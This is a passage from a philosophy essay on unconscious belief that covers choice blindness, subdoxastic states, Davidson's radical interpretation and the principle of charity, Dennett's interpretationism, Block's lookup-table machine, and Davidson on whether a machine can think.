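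Telling people a single fact that ought to change their minds is more informative. Participants in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle* (2016) considered two people, Jonathan and Elizabeth, one of whom was a doctor and the other a nurse. They rated how likely each was to be the doctor and took an Implicit Association Test, both before and after learning the answer. At first they rated the two as equally likely, but their implicit test results favoured Jonathan. When they learned that Elizabeth was the doctor, their ratings changed to match, but their implicit results still favoured Jonathan. In a further experiment with two men, both measures changed to match the facts. Implicit test results can therefore change in response to a new fact, but apparently not when the fact goes against a strong stereotype.

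The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that some other results are hard to explain unless people draw inferences from their implicit attitudes. *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* accepts that implicit attitudes are not mere associations but denies that they are beliefs, because they lead to further conclusions only in some cases, while beliefs do so generally and systematically. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* replies that the states behind what we say are also imperfect at responding to evidence and supporting inference, so they have no better claim to be beliefs than implicit attitudes do.

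Philosophers have not settled the question. *Irrationality* (Sullivan-Bissett 2025), a survey of the field, describes Sue, who is committed to racial justice but interprets a black man's neutral behaviour as aggressive. Sullivan-Bissett thinks it is hard to say exactly what is irrational about Sue until we know what implicit bias is. The evidence above suggests there may be no single answer, because one person may have a general expectation that affects nearly everything she does, while another may only be a few milliseconds slower at sorting names.

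### Carrying out a hypnotist's order

The person in Bernheim's experiment can avow the impulse to perform the act, but not why he has it. Friebe notes that such behaviour succeeds and comes about in the right way, unlike cases where someone does what he wanted only by a fluke.

This is good evidence for an unconscious cause with particular content, but not obviously for an unconscious belief. An order tells someone what to do, so the state it leaves behind is more like an intention. He may also need an unconscious belief about how much time has passed, although a mechanism like the timer in the brain chip could do the same job.

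Suppose a person has been ordered to open the umbrella in the hall stand, but someone has moved it. If he goes to the stand and makes an opening movement with empty hands, he has little more than a disposition to make that movement. If he looks for another umbrella, the order is combining with what he knows about umbrellas and where people keep them. If he gives up the idea on learning that the umbrella is fragile and valuable, the order is also competing with his other desires. Freud's short description shows that the order was active while it was unconscious, but it includes no variations like these, so it doesn't show how widely the order could interact with the rest of the person's mind.

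Friebe is mainly interested in neurotic behaviour, where there is no hypnotist to tell us the content of the cause. In one of Freud's cases, a husband was impotent on his wedding night, and a faked bloodstain probably failed to hide this from the housemaid. Years later the wife performed an obsessive ritual which, on Freud's interpretation, was meant to convince the housemaid that he had not been impotent. Friebe argues that a belief and a desire cause the ritual but can't make it reasonable. If this is right, the belief and desire are strangely cut off from evidence, since the wife presumably knows that what a housemaid thinks about one night years ago no longer matters, and an ordinary belief would have led her to stop.

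### Information that the rest of the mind cannot use

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) describes psychological states that help to cause our beliefs but are not beliefs. He calls them subdoxastic, roughly "below belief". For example, English speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, usually without being able to say how they know. Perhaps they have stored information about the rules of English that guides how they speak and understand others, even though most of them could not state the rules.

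Bela Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When the copies were identical, the pattern looked flat. When Julesz shifted part of one copy sideways, that part appeared in front of or behind the rest. The viewers could report the depth but not the shift that caused it. E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one with the pupils enlarged. The men regularly found that photograph more attractive but couldn't say why.

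Stich thinks these states aren't beliefs because people can't normally report their contents and because the states are largely cut off from inference. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she comes to believe that English has this rule, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But she may have had the rule stored since childhood, helping her to speak without ever leading her to any conclusion about Chomsky. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because a belief can combine with others to support almost any conclusion.

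Hess's photographs suggest that the second condition matters more. Some of the men might have noticed the pupils if someone had asked, just as we can usually report a belief when the subject comes up. Stich still finds it odd to say they already believed the pupils were larger. They would not, for example, have combined this information with a belief that the earlobes were also larger to conclude that several features had changed.

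Stich makes an exception for Freudian cases. If a mechanism actively blocks someone's access to a state, we may still be willing to call that state a belief. On Stich's account, then, the man in the office could believe it is Thursday even though he sincerely says "Wednesday", but never drawing any conclusions from its being Thursday would count heavily against his having that belief.

A later essay with the same title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, separates Stich's two conditions. It describes someone who is disposed to judge that a rule holds, and believes that if it holds then Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to draw the conclusion. We would probably say that he believes the rule holds but reasons badly. If so, Stich's conditions are not both necessary. A person can have a belief he can state but rarely uses, and perhaps also one he uses constantly but can't state.

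### Giving reasons for a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explain the choice. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. They objected on only 13 per cent of these trials. On the rest, they usually explained why they preferred a face they had not chosen. The researchers called this choice blindness.

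Anyone who failed to notice the switch had an ordinary false belief about which face he had chosen. His explanation is puzzling because he may sincerely mention something about the face in his hand that played no part in his choice. The man in the office can say just as sincerely that he stayed late because a colleague needed help, but his saying so gives us little reason to think that he would have stayed on any other evening.

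Researchers have repeatedly found that few people object to a switch straight away, but many more say later that something was wrong. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore reported 16.9 per cent of 160 switches at once. After a general question about problems with the task, 75 per cent of them had reported at least one switch. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that detection among 87 adolescents was about 10 per cent immediately and about 56 per cent in retrospect. Detection also varies with the materials. It was 34 per cent for neutral faces and 18 per cent for sad ones in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, and 40.5 per cent in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, where researchers altered people's answers on a rating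 scale.

Many participants may notice the switch but be too polite or embarrassed to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested the possibility with 64 people. Each made 30 choices between pictures on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture 8 times. Participants often said afterwards that they had noticed switches they had not reported. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, widened at the wrong pictures whether or not they reported the switch. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect the switches but hesitate to say so.

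Participants' later reports support this conclusion better than their pupil dilation does. Dilation shows that the switch affected the person, but that effect could come from a subdoxastic state, like the one that registered pupil size in Hess's experiment. Participants also had more chances to become suspicious, with 8 switches instead of the original 3. The results give good reason to doubt that 87 per cent of switches in the original experiment went unnoticed, but they don't show how many did.

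A participant who noticed the switch and kept quiet acted as if he believed he had chosen this picture, but he did not believe it. Another participant who didn't notice may have said the same words and believed them. To tell these two people apart, the researchers had to change the situation by asking later and making it easier to admit that something had gone wrong.

### Comparing the cases

The table applies the four tests to the state that seems to conflict with what the person says, or that he cannot report.

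| Case | Combines with different desires | Responds to evidence | Supports inference | Persists across situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear on the walkway | Hardly | Hardly | No | Only while the drop is in view |
| Price's ladder | Unclear | No | Little | No, it goes when the person is in a hurry |
| Juliet's low expectations | Yes | Slowly | In part | Yes |
| A hypnotist's order | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Until the person carries it out |
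| Stored rules of grammar | Hardly | Mainly while learning the language | Hardly | Yes |
| The man who also cashes his ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as the story goes |

Persistence alone doesn't show that a state is a belief, because a speaker's grammar lasts for decades without being one. Resistance to evidence doesn't rule out belief either. Sullivan-Bissett describes Katie, who believes that her wife is faithful despite strong evidence of an affair. Katie's belief is irrational, but we don't doubt that it is a belief, since she presumably relies on it when planning for the two of them and would defend it to her friends.

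A state's ability to combine with different desires and support inference is stronger evidence of belief, because a reflex, a habit or a timer would need a separate connection for every new situation. If the man cashes his ticket, moves his car and turns down the two-day job, a belief that it is Thursday explains all three. An explanation in terms of dispositions would need a new disposition for each action, or one so general that it is hard to distinguish from a belief.

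### Crane's alternative

All four tests assume there is a particular state to test. Crane rejects this assumption because he treats an attribution of belief as a simplified model of a person's whole outlook. Such a model can fit the outlook in some respects and not in others.

Crane develops an example from Dennett. Sam, an art critic, praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. He may be blinded by love, or he may be pretending out of loyalty. Crane supposes that Sam could nominate his son for an important prize in complete secrecy, but doesn't. Sam may not think his son is a great artist, or he may think so but have scruples about helping him. Crane thinks there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether Sam believes his son is a great artist, because Sam has too many dispositions towards his son, and some of them conflict.

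If this is right, we should expect mixed results from the four tests. Juliet's expectations and preferences may overlap so much that "she believes that black students are less able" describes some of her conduct well and some of it badly. With further tests, we could learn where the description fits, but we would not uncover a hidden belief that settled whether she believes it.

Crane and Farkas add that finding out what we believe is often hard to separate from making up our minds. They imagine Sally, who worries about the treatment of dairy cows but keeps buying milk. After reflecting on her habits, she may conclude that she never really thought it was wrong, or she may become a vegan. They think there may be no fact about whether she has discovered a belief or formed one. Research on choice blindness offers some support, since researchers have reported that people's preferences can shift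 after they receive the option they rejected.

The same could be true of the man in the office when his wife lays out the evidence and he says, "I must have known it was Thursday." He may be making sense of a confused state of mind rather than reporting a belief he had all evening. This is quite plausible if he only avoided a calendar and a telephone, but less plausible if he had also moved his car and cashed his ticket before she said anything, because what he concluded afterwards can't explain what he had already done.

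## Interpretationism about belief

Suppose the man in the office cashes his raffle ticket, moves his car and turns down the two-day job. The best explanation of these actions includes a belief that today is Thursday, which most of us would take as strong evidence that he has that belief. Interpretationists make the stronger claim that he has the belief if the best interpretation of his behaviour ascribes it to him, perhaps with some further conditions.

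Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give a short definition on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They add that the system need not be conscious, and that no particular neuron has to correspond to each belief. Unconscious belief is therefore no special problem for an interpretationist. A good interpretation has to account for the man's sincere "Wednesday" as part of his behaviour, along with the car and the ticket. Which beliefs he has then depends on what makes one interpretation better than another.

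### Interpreting someone from scratch

Davidson imagines an interpreter who starts out knowing nothing about what a speaker believes, wants or means by her words, and he calls the interpreter's task radical interpretation. The interpreter can't work these things out one at a time. If he knew what a sentence meant, he could tell what she believed from her holding it true, and if he knew what she believed, he could work out what the sentence meant. Her choices depend on both her beliefs and her desires. In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980), Davidson sketches a way to work out her beliefs, desires and meanings together.

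His evidence is which of two sentences she would rather have true. An interpreter might be able to tell this without knowing what either sentence means. (Preferring is itself a mental attitude, so Davidson isn't trying to define the mind in terms of bodily movements.)

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already shown how to infer both beliefs and desires from simple choices. Suppose someone prefers a horse to a hen, but doesn't care whether a coin toss gives her the horse on heads and the hen on tails or the other way round. Then she must think heads as likely as tails. Once that probability is fixed, we can use her choices between other gambles to work out how much more she values one thing than another, and then how likely she thinks everything else is. But an interpreter can't offer gambles to someone whose language he doesn't understand. Davidson therefore uses a theory by the philosopher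 Richard Jeffrey that doesn't require gambles. Jeffrey assigned probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, while Davidson assigns them to uninterpreted sentences.

Write P(s) for how probable she thinks it is that s is true, and D(s) for how much she would welcome its being true. If she gives no probability to s and t both being true, and some probability to at least one of them, then:

D(s or t) = [P(s) × D(s) + P(t) × D(t)] / [P(s) + P(t)]

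The desirability of "s or t" is an average of the desirabilities of s and t, weighted toward the more likely sentence. For example, "It will rain or there will be an earthquake" is hardly worse than "It will rain" for someone who thinks an earthquake is extremely unlikely.

Now let t be "not-s". Since "s or not-s" is true whatever happens, nobody has a reason to hope for it or fear it, and Jeffrey gives it a desirability of zero. The formula then becomes P(s) × D(s) + P(not-s) × D(not-s) = 0. The two probabilities add up to 1, so we can solve for the first:

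P(s) = 1 / [1 − D(s)/D(not-s)]

If rain has a desirability of −8 for her and no rain has a desirability of 2, she gives rain a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Dry weather is only mildly good news because she was expecting it.

The interpreter starts with the order of a person's preferences, without any numbers. Suppose the person would be equally pleased for "The train is on time" and "The parcel has come" to be true, but would mind a late train more than a missing parcel. She must think the parcel is less likely to have come, since people are less disappointed to miss something they hardly expected. From enough comparisons of this kind, and some assumptions about how wide her preferences range, the interpreter can work out a scale of probabilities and then a scale of desirabilities.

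To make these comparisons, the interpreter has to know which sentence is the negation of which, but he doesn't yet understand any of her words. Davidson addresses this problem using a consequence of the formula. A sentence and its negation can't both be more desirable than a logical truth such as "s or not-s", or both be less desirable. He states this rule using only one connective, "not both", which is enough to define "not", "and", "or" and the rest. He then argues that if an expression in her language obeys the rule throughout her preferences, it must mean "not both".

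The interpreter must still find out what her sentences are about. He uses patterns among the sentences she holds true to identify her words for "all", "some" and "is the same as". He then looks at what causes her to give a sentence a high probability. If she regularly gives one a high probability when rain is falling nearby, and not otherwise, he guesses that it is true if and only if it is raining. For words further from observation, he notes what she counts as evidence. If her confidence in a sentence he doesn't yet understand rises whenever she becomes more confident that the barometer is falling, the sentence may be about a coming storm.

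Davidson's account of interpretation is meant to show how beliefs, desires and meanings depend on one another, and that someone could in principle discover them all without assuming any of them at the start. He says that people do not actually come to understand each other this way.

### Charity and holism

The method works only if the speaker is fairly reasonable. If she preferred both rain and its absence to a logical truth, the formula would give no probability for rain. If she randomly gave high probabilities to sentences about rain, the interpreter could never match those sentences to the weather. He therefore has to assume that she is largely consistent and that most of her beliefs about her surroundings are true. This assumption is called the principle of charity, and the interpreter can apply it only by his own standards of consistency and truth.

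Davidson thinks charity is unavoidable because of what he calls the holistic character of the mental, meaning that a belief has its content only through its relations to many others. We can't credit someone with the thought that a piece of ice is melting unless she has many true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold and solid and has something to do with water. Gozzano (1999), in *Davidson on Rationality and Irrationality*, quotes another of Davidson's examples. Some of the ancients supposedly believed that the earth was flat, but Davidson asks whether we can be sure they were thinking about the earth if they had no idea that it was a large, cool body circling a hot star.

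People can still be badly wrong. Davidson once came home from work at Princeton, found his neighbour's wife in the house and was slightly surprised when she offered him a drink. He thought someone had moved the furniture, and then that much of it was new. Then he realised that the room was a mirror image of his own, and that he had walked into the house next door. His conduct until then had been absurd, but we can understand nearly all of it by attributing to him one false belief, that he was at home.

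In that case charity is easy to apply, because one mistake explains everything. It is harder to apply to the man in the office. If we credit him with the belief that it is Thursday, what he did that evening makes sense, but he contradicts himself when he says "Wednesday". If we don't, he is consistent, but we have no good explanation of why he moved the car. The principle of charity is a reason to avoid both results, but it doesn't settle which is worse.

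### The umbrella

More than one interpretation may fit a person's behavior, even if she is perfectly consistent. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work. On one interpretation, she thinks there is a 0.2 chance of rain, and getting wet would be a loss of 10 units on whatever scale measures her desires. On another, she thinks the chance is 0.5, and getting wet would be a loss of only 4. The expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is 2 on both interpretations.

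Looking at more of her choices would not let us tell these apart, because we can always adjust her desires to fit. An act's expected utility is the sum, over the possible states of the world, of each state's probability times the act's utility in that state. Suppose we replace each state's probability p with a new probability q, where neither is zero, and multiply every utility in that state by p/q. Each term p × u becomes q × (p/q) × u, which is the same number, so every act keeps its expected utility and every choice stays the same.

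Here we multiply everything that happens in the rain by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and everything that happens in dry weather by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If carrying the umbrella originally cost her 1 in any weather, the two interpretations compare like this:

| | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cost of getting wet | 10 | 4 |
| Cost of carrying the umbrella in rain | 1 | 0.4 |
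| Cost of carrying it in dry weather | 1 | 1.6 |
| Expected loss without the umbrella | 2 | 2 |
| Expected loss with the umbrella | 1 | 1 |

Oddly, on the second interpretation, carrying the umbrella bothers her four times as much in dry weather as in rain. The same goes for anything else that matters equally in both on the first interpretation. Suppose we offer her a choice between five pounds if it rains and five pounds if it stays dry, and she bets on dry weather. On the first interpretation, she does so because she thinks it will probably stay dry. On the second, she thinks rain is as likely as not, and she bets on dry weather because she values five pounds four times as much in dry weather as in rain.

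We can exclude this by requiring that some utilities not vary with the state. If five pounds is worth the same to her whatever the weather, her bet shows that she thinks rain is less likely than not, and a few more bets will determine the probability she gives it. Ramsey imposed a similar requirement by using events that people don't care about for their own sake. Jeffrey's theory has no such requirement, and Davidson accepts that the same preferences then fit different desirabilities if we change the probabilities to match.

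Charity can also break the tie. If she has just heard a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain and has no reason to doubt it, the first interpretation makes her belief fit her evidence. It also gives her desires we can recognise. But neither charity nor the requirement about utilities comes from her choices, which fit both interpretations perfectly.

Critics object that there should be a fact about how likely the woman thinks rain is, whether or not anyone's rules for interpreting her pick it out. Davidson answers a similar worry about meaning and belief by saying that we can give the same weight in grams or in ounces. The comparison seems weak at first, because an ounce and 28 grams are roughly the same weight, while thinking rain unlikely and thinking it as likely as not seem to be different states of mind. He could answer that we should compare whole interpretations, each with its own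 probabilities and desires, just as we compare "28 grams" with "one ounce" and not 28 with one. Charity would then be like an agreement to weigh everybody in grams. Anyone who thinks the woman can just tell how confident she is will find this hard to accept.

The man in the office presents the same problem. On Mele's account he might only suspect that it is Thursday and dread the dinner very much. Or he might be fairly sure that it is Thursday and dread the dinner less. His staying late fits both. His other choices help only if we assume that a raffle prize or a parking fine matters as much to him on Thursday as on any other day. (People who infer an AI system's goals from its behaviour face a similar difficulty.)

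### Dennett and Lewis

Dennett's version of interpretationism starts from prediction. To predict a chess computer's next move, we could work from its physics (the physical stance) or from how its designers meant it to work (the design stance), but both methods are usually too complicated to be practical. The intentional stance is much easier. We treat the machine as a rational opponent that knows the rules and wants to win, and ask what such an opponent would do. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, notes that Dennett's early papers could be read as treating this only as a convenient fiction. By 1979 Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really is a believer, and that it has the beliefs we would attribute to it under the most predictive interpretation.

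In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett explained what sort of fact this is. A page of black and white dots contains a real pattern if there is a way to describe it more briefly than by listing every dot, even if the description gets a few dots wrong. Beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour in this sense, because they let us predict a great deal of it from a little information. Two people may describe the same dots differently, each with a different set of errors, and Dennett thinks that sometimes there is no fact about which of them is right.

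Byrne distinguishes Dennett's interpreter from Davidson's. He calls Dennett's a Homely Interpreter, who watches someone and applies our everyday methods without making mistakes. Davidson's interpreter uses a method nobody uses in everyday life, and Byrne thinks someone could in principle apply it in a laboratory to a complete set of data about a person they had never met.

David Lewis also wrote about radical interpretation. He asked how the other facts about a man called Karl determine the facts about Karl's beliefs, not how anyone could find out what Karl believes. Byrne therefore doesn't count Lewis as an interpretationist. Ball describes a more recent view that is close to Lewis's but is still called interpretationism. On this view, a person has whatever mental states a correct interpretation attributes to them.

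Lewis's way of putting the question avoids some difficulties. Byrne imagines a believer who gives off rays that confuse any interpreter who comes near, and another who believes, correctly, that nobody is observing him. An interpreter who had to be present would get the first man's beliefs wrong and would change the second man's belief by observing him. These problems don't arise if interpretation is only a way of describing which facts fix a person's beliefs, because no interpreter then needs to be present.

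A more ordinary case of Byrne's is a problem for any view that relies on actual behaviour. You are walking in a wood, thinking about philosophy, when you see a rabbit in the grass. You give no sign of it and soon forget it. You briefly believed there was a rabbit there, and you would have said so to a passing hunter, but nobody could have discovered this by watching you. Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, replies that someone has a thought if there would be enough evidence of it in at least one suitable situation, even if there is none in the actual one. She applies this to a paralysed cosmologist whose doctors think she is in a coma. If surgeons gave the cosmologist a device that let her control a cursor, she could tell them what she had been thinking about.

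Byrne objects that an interpreter could never know so much about what someone would have done. This is a good objection to the claim that we can always find out what people believe, but not to the claim that facts about what they would have done determine what they believe. It also matters which situations count as suitable. If years of analysis count, as they did for MacIntyre, then the man may already have a belief that he could avow only after years of analysis. But analysis might also give him a belief that he didn't have before.

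### Child's distinction and the thermostat

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that the philosopher William Child distinguished two kinds of interpretationism. On pure interpretationism, being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them. On supplemented interpretationism, it is enough only if certain background conditions also hold. Child's Oxford dissertation, *Causation and Interpretation* (1989), considers whether interpretationism can be combined with the idea that concepts like action and perception are essentially causal. Someone who combines them might require, for example, that a belief help cause the behaviour it explains.

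Child also asked whether having a belief consists in being interpretable, or whether the two merely always go together. The answer makes little difference to who counts as a believer, so we can leave the question aside.

Pure interpretationism seems too generous, because we can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. Dennett replies, in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's report of his view on thermometers, that a thing has beliefs only if attributing them explains more than treating it as a physical system or an artefact would. Anyone who knows how a thermostat works can predict its behaviour just as well without mentioning belief.

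This reply makes belief depend on how good the alternatives are. A child who knows nothing about switches may find it very useful to attribute beliefs to a thermostat, while a being who could calculate the movements of every particle might have no use for attributing beliefs to anyone. Dennett replies that such a being would still miss the pattern. Holism gives a better reason to exclude the thermostat. It has no other beliefs about rooms or heat, so nothing makes its supposed belief about the temperature of the room rather than, say, the shape of a metal strip. Lederman and Mahowald are more permissive, and stress that interpretationism is compatible with very simple creatures having beliefs.

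### Block's machine

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because of how they process information. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all. He wants an example that doesn't rely on how easily people are fooled, so he needs a machine without the limits of Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. That program, about two hundred lines long, impressed Weizenbaum's secretary so much that she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, but anyone who set out to explore what it could do soon found its limits.

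As Cameron describes it, the machine contains a list of every sensible conversation of up to an hour, which a large team of programmers has drawn up. When someone types a remark, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its next line. When the person answers, it finds all the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. Block also imagines a version with a robot body and a stored response to every possible sequence of sights and sounds. He thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

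This is awkward for anyone who was persuaded by the examples of the man's car and raffle ticket. A timer in his brain could not explain those examples because it would need a separate connection for every new situation, but Block's machine does have one for every situation.

Block's machine would be impossible to build, since even the one-hour version would need to store more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that this doesn't matter if interpretationists are telling us what belief is, because a definition must hold for impossible machines as well. That seems right, but the impossibility does matter if we are asking what a real person's behaviour shows. Nobody can store enough answers for a whole life, so when someone acts sensibly in enough new situations, we can be confident that he isn't relying on stored answers.

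In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows this. Cameron explains Ben-Yami's argument with *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and whispers to Christian what to say to Roxane. Christian's speeches show no poetic talent of his own. Similarly, the machine's answers came from its programmers and show no intelligence of its own, as an interpreter who knew its history could tell.

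Cameron is not convinced by the comparison, because Cyrano hears what Roxane says and thinks up a reply, whereas the programmers never hear the conversation. Christian may also lack poetic talent, but he can still think the thoughts he repeats, and that is the kind of ability in question.

Cameron prefers Child's reply, that the machine does have beliefs. The machine's searching goes on below the level at which it makes sense to ask what anyone thinks, so we are wrong to imagine it looking up answers as a person might look up phrases in a book without understanding them. It doesn't consult its list in that sense, any more than we consult our neurons. Dennett, who also holds that the machine thinks, compares it to an Oscar Wilde who lies awake preparing retorts for later use. Cameron rightly says this comparison fails, because Wilde would have thought of the retorts himself.

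Child's reply rebuts one bad reason for denying that the machine has beliefs, but I don't think it rebuts the best one. When the man in the office moves his car and cashes his ticket because he believes it is Thursday, one belief helps to cause both acts. In Block's machine, one stored entry would produce the first act and a different entry the second, and nothing connects them except that the programmers thought both were sensible. If a reason has to be a cause, as Davidson holds, the machine may have nothing that could be its reason for both. Cameron sets the question of mental causation aside, so this objection remains, though it works only for someone who adds a causal condition to interpretationism.

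### Peacocke's body

Christopher Peacocke imagines a human body with no brain. Radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars, which holds a vast list of conditionals specifying what a typical human with a given history would do in response to any stimulation. The body therefore behaves just as a human would. Peacocke thinks this Martian marionette has no beliefs or desires.

To remove some distracting features of the story, Byrne suggests shrinking the computer and putting it inside the skull, which ought to make no difference to whether the body has a mind. Dennett says that if the computer controls only this body, the person keeps his brain in an unusual place, but that if it coordinates many bodies for purposes of its own, the beliefs belong to the Martian program.

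These points about the distance and the Martians are sensible, but they do not address Peacocke's complaint that nothing in the computer is related to anything else as beliefs are related to memories, experiences and intentions. Putting the list of conditionals inside the skull would not change that. Cameron replies, as she did about Block's machine, that the conditionals belong to a lower level and may still support real beliefs at a higher one. Whether they do depends, again, on whether we require the beliefs to cause anything.

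### Does the gap close?

According to pure interpretationism, anyone who behaves in every way as if he believed something does believe it. This behaviour includes everything he would do in other circumstances, so no difference remains between believing it and only acting as if he did. On this view, an as-if theorist who says that something in a man makes him act in all these ways as if it were Thursday has said that the man believes it is Thursday.

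People who praised Stalin out of fear didn't behave "in every way" like believers, because they would have stopped if they had felt safe. The man in the office doesn't either, because he says that it is Wednesday. A pure interpretationist has to look for the best interpretation of everything the man does, including that answer, and may conclude that he has both beliefs or that there is no settled fact about what he believes.

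Davidson can sound like a pure interpretationist. Byrne quotes his remark that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's beliefs "is all there is to learn". But his interpreter knows about more than behaviour. He also has to know what in the world has caused it. Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact replica of him. The replica would walk, talk and answer questions just as he did. Davidson denied that it would have any thoughts, because it had never encountered any of the things it seemed to be talking about. Cameron suspects that he was wrong about this, and it is unclear whether he would have said the same after the replica had lived in his house for several years. But if he was right, something can act in every way as if it believed that today is Thursday and not believe it. For Davidson, then, the gap stays open.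 (He had more to say about what a machine would need in order to think.)

This doesn't much help the as-if theorist with the man in the office, who has lived through hundreds of Thursdays and learned the word in the usual way. If whatever guides his conduct also developed in the usual way and causes what he does, it meets Davidson's extra conditions. Those conditions would exclude replicas and perhaps machines, but not an ordinary unconscious believer.

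### How much inconsistency a believer can have

If interpreters must find people largely consistent, there is a limit to how many contradictory beliefs anyone can have. We can say that the man believes both that it is Thursday and that it is Wednesday because the rest of what he thinks about days, dinners and calendars makes sense. If he also thought that Thursday came after Friday, that a week had two days, and that Wednesday was a place, we would no longer have any reason to say that his beliefs were about Thursday or Wednesday, and so no reason to say that they contradicted each other.

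Davidson admits that charity is "opposed to the partitioning of the mind", since he divided the mind to make room for inconsistency. He replies that this is a matter of degree, because we can understand small departures from reason against a background that makes sense, while large ones make us doubt that we have understood anything. He also thinks that no theory entirely avoids the problem. If we explain irrationality too well, we turn it into a hidden kind of rationality, and if we attribute it too freely, we lose the background we need to count anything as irrational.

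The strain is easier to see in the method of radical interpretation, where Jeffrey's formula gives each sentence one probability. If one part of the man's mind is nearly certain that it is Thursday and another is nearly certain that it isn't, his preferences as a whole may not fit any single set of probabilities. An interpreter would first have to sort the preferences by which part of the mind they belong to. But he can only sort them by what they show about the man's beliefs, which is what he was trying to find out. If the man is otherwise consistent, the interpreter can start with the many preferences that don't depend on what day it is, but he has fewer preferences to start with when the mind is more divided.

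Gozzano argues that holism and partition are incompatible. In his example, Carlos has bought one lottery ticket and knows how lotteries work, but he runs up debts and tells people that he will soon be rich. On Davidson's view, one part of Carlos's mind contains the belief that he will probably win, and another contains the belief that he almost certainly won't. But each belief needs a whole network of other beliefs about lotteries, chance and money, and each network needs its own principles of reasoning. Carlos would therefore have two copies of nearly all his beliefs and principles, as would anyone else with contradictory beliefs.

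Davidson's parts overlap, however, so both can use the same beliefs about what a lottery is. Gozzano considers a smaller division of this sort and asks how we could choose which beliefs each part needs unless some beliefs are part of the meaning of "lottery" and others aren't. Davidson would not want to rely on that distinction, but he doesn't need a precise list. It is enough that the two beliefs share most of their surrounding beliefs and that a few principles, such as following one's total evidence, fail to operate on one of them. Gozzano's argument does show that a part of the mind can't be both small and self-sufficient.

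In Gozzano's own solution, Carlos's mind is undivided. Carlos simply believes that he will win, and the division is between his mind and the more rational mind that we, as interpreters, would expect him to have. Gozzano accepts the consequence that a man alone on an island could not be irrational. The solution works fairly well for Carlos, since nearly everything he does fits the belief that he will win. It works less well for the man in the office, because his own conduct supports one belief and his own sincere answer supports the other, so his interpreters have not added either side of the conflict.

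In *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, Daniel O'Brien (2006) thinks that Davidson demands too much consistency. He imagines a city, Gullible, whose inhabitants feel morally bound to believe whatever anyone tells them. Mischievous tourists have told them many falsehoods, so they hold contradictory beliefs on many subjects. They say they expect no rain, yet take their raincoats. They argue fiercely that meat is murder, then enjoy steak tartare with the tourists. At any moment a citizen is aware of at most one of the two contradictory beliefs and acts on whichever is uppermost, or hesitates as first one and then the other comes to mind. O'Brien claims that we can understand these people once we know about their moral code.

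We can identify the citizens' contradictions only because many of their other beliefs are correct. They know, for example, that raincoats keep off rain and that steak is meat. Davidson could therefore accept that a person may have contradictory beliefs on almost any subject, provided that enough of the surrounding beliefs on each subject agree. This is more inconsistency than he usually seems to allow, and it leaves room for one person to have many unconscious beliefs.

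## Davidson on whether a machine can think

Davidson denied that the replica made by lightning had any thoughts, but he did not think that only creatures born in the usual way can have them. In two essays from 1990, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation", he discusses what a machine would need in order to think. He finds no reason in principle why a computer could not think, but he sets several conditions and argues that a conversation by text can't show whether a machine meets them.

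### What a conversation by text leaves out

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator types questions to an unseen woman and an unseen computer, and tries to work out which is the woman. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and the computer is programmed to deceive. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator in five minutes, and Davidson thought this was probably right. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models, the text-generating systems behind current chatbots, now reliably pass short controlled tests of this kind. People still disagree about what passing shows.

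Davidson changes Turing's test, because something could think and still be easy to tell from a person. He also remarks that even a pebble might do quite well in Turing's version, if the interrogator took it for a truculent woman. Davidson's version has just one object, and the interrogator has to decide whether it is thinking.

Davidson accepts that if the object's answers are in perfect English and show knowledge of the world, thought must be responsible for them, not accident. But the thought may be the programmer's. A programmer who understood English could have worked out how words connect with things, then given the machine only the connections between words. The machine would then mean nothing by the sentences on the screen, even though the sentences have a meaning. The interrogator would read the same answers whether or not the machine meant anything by them.

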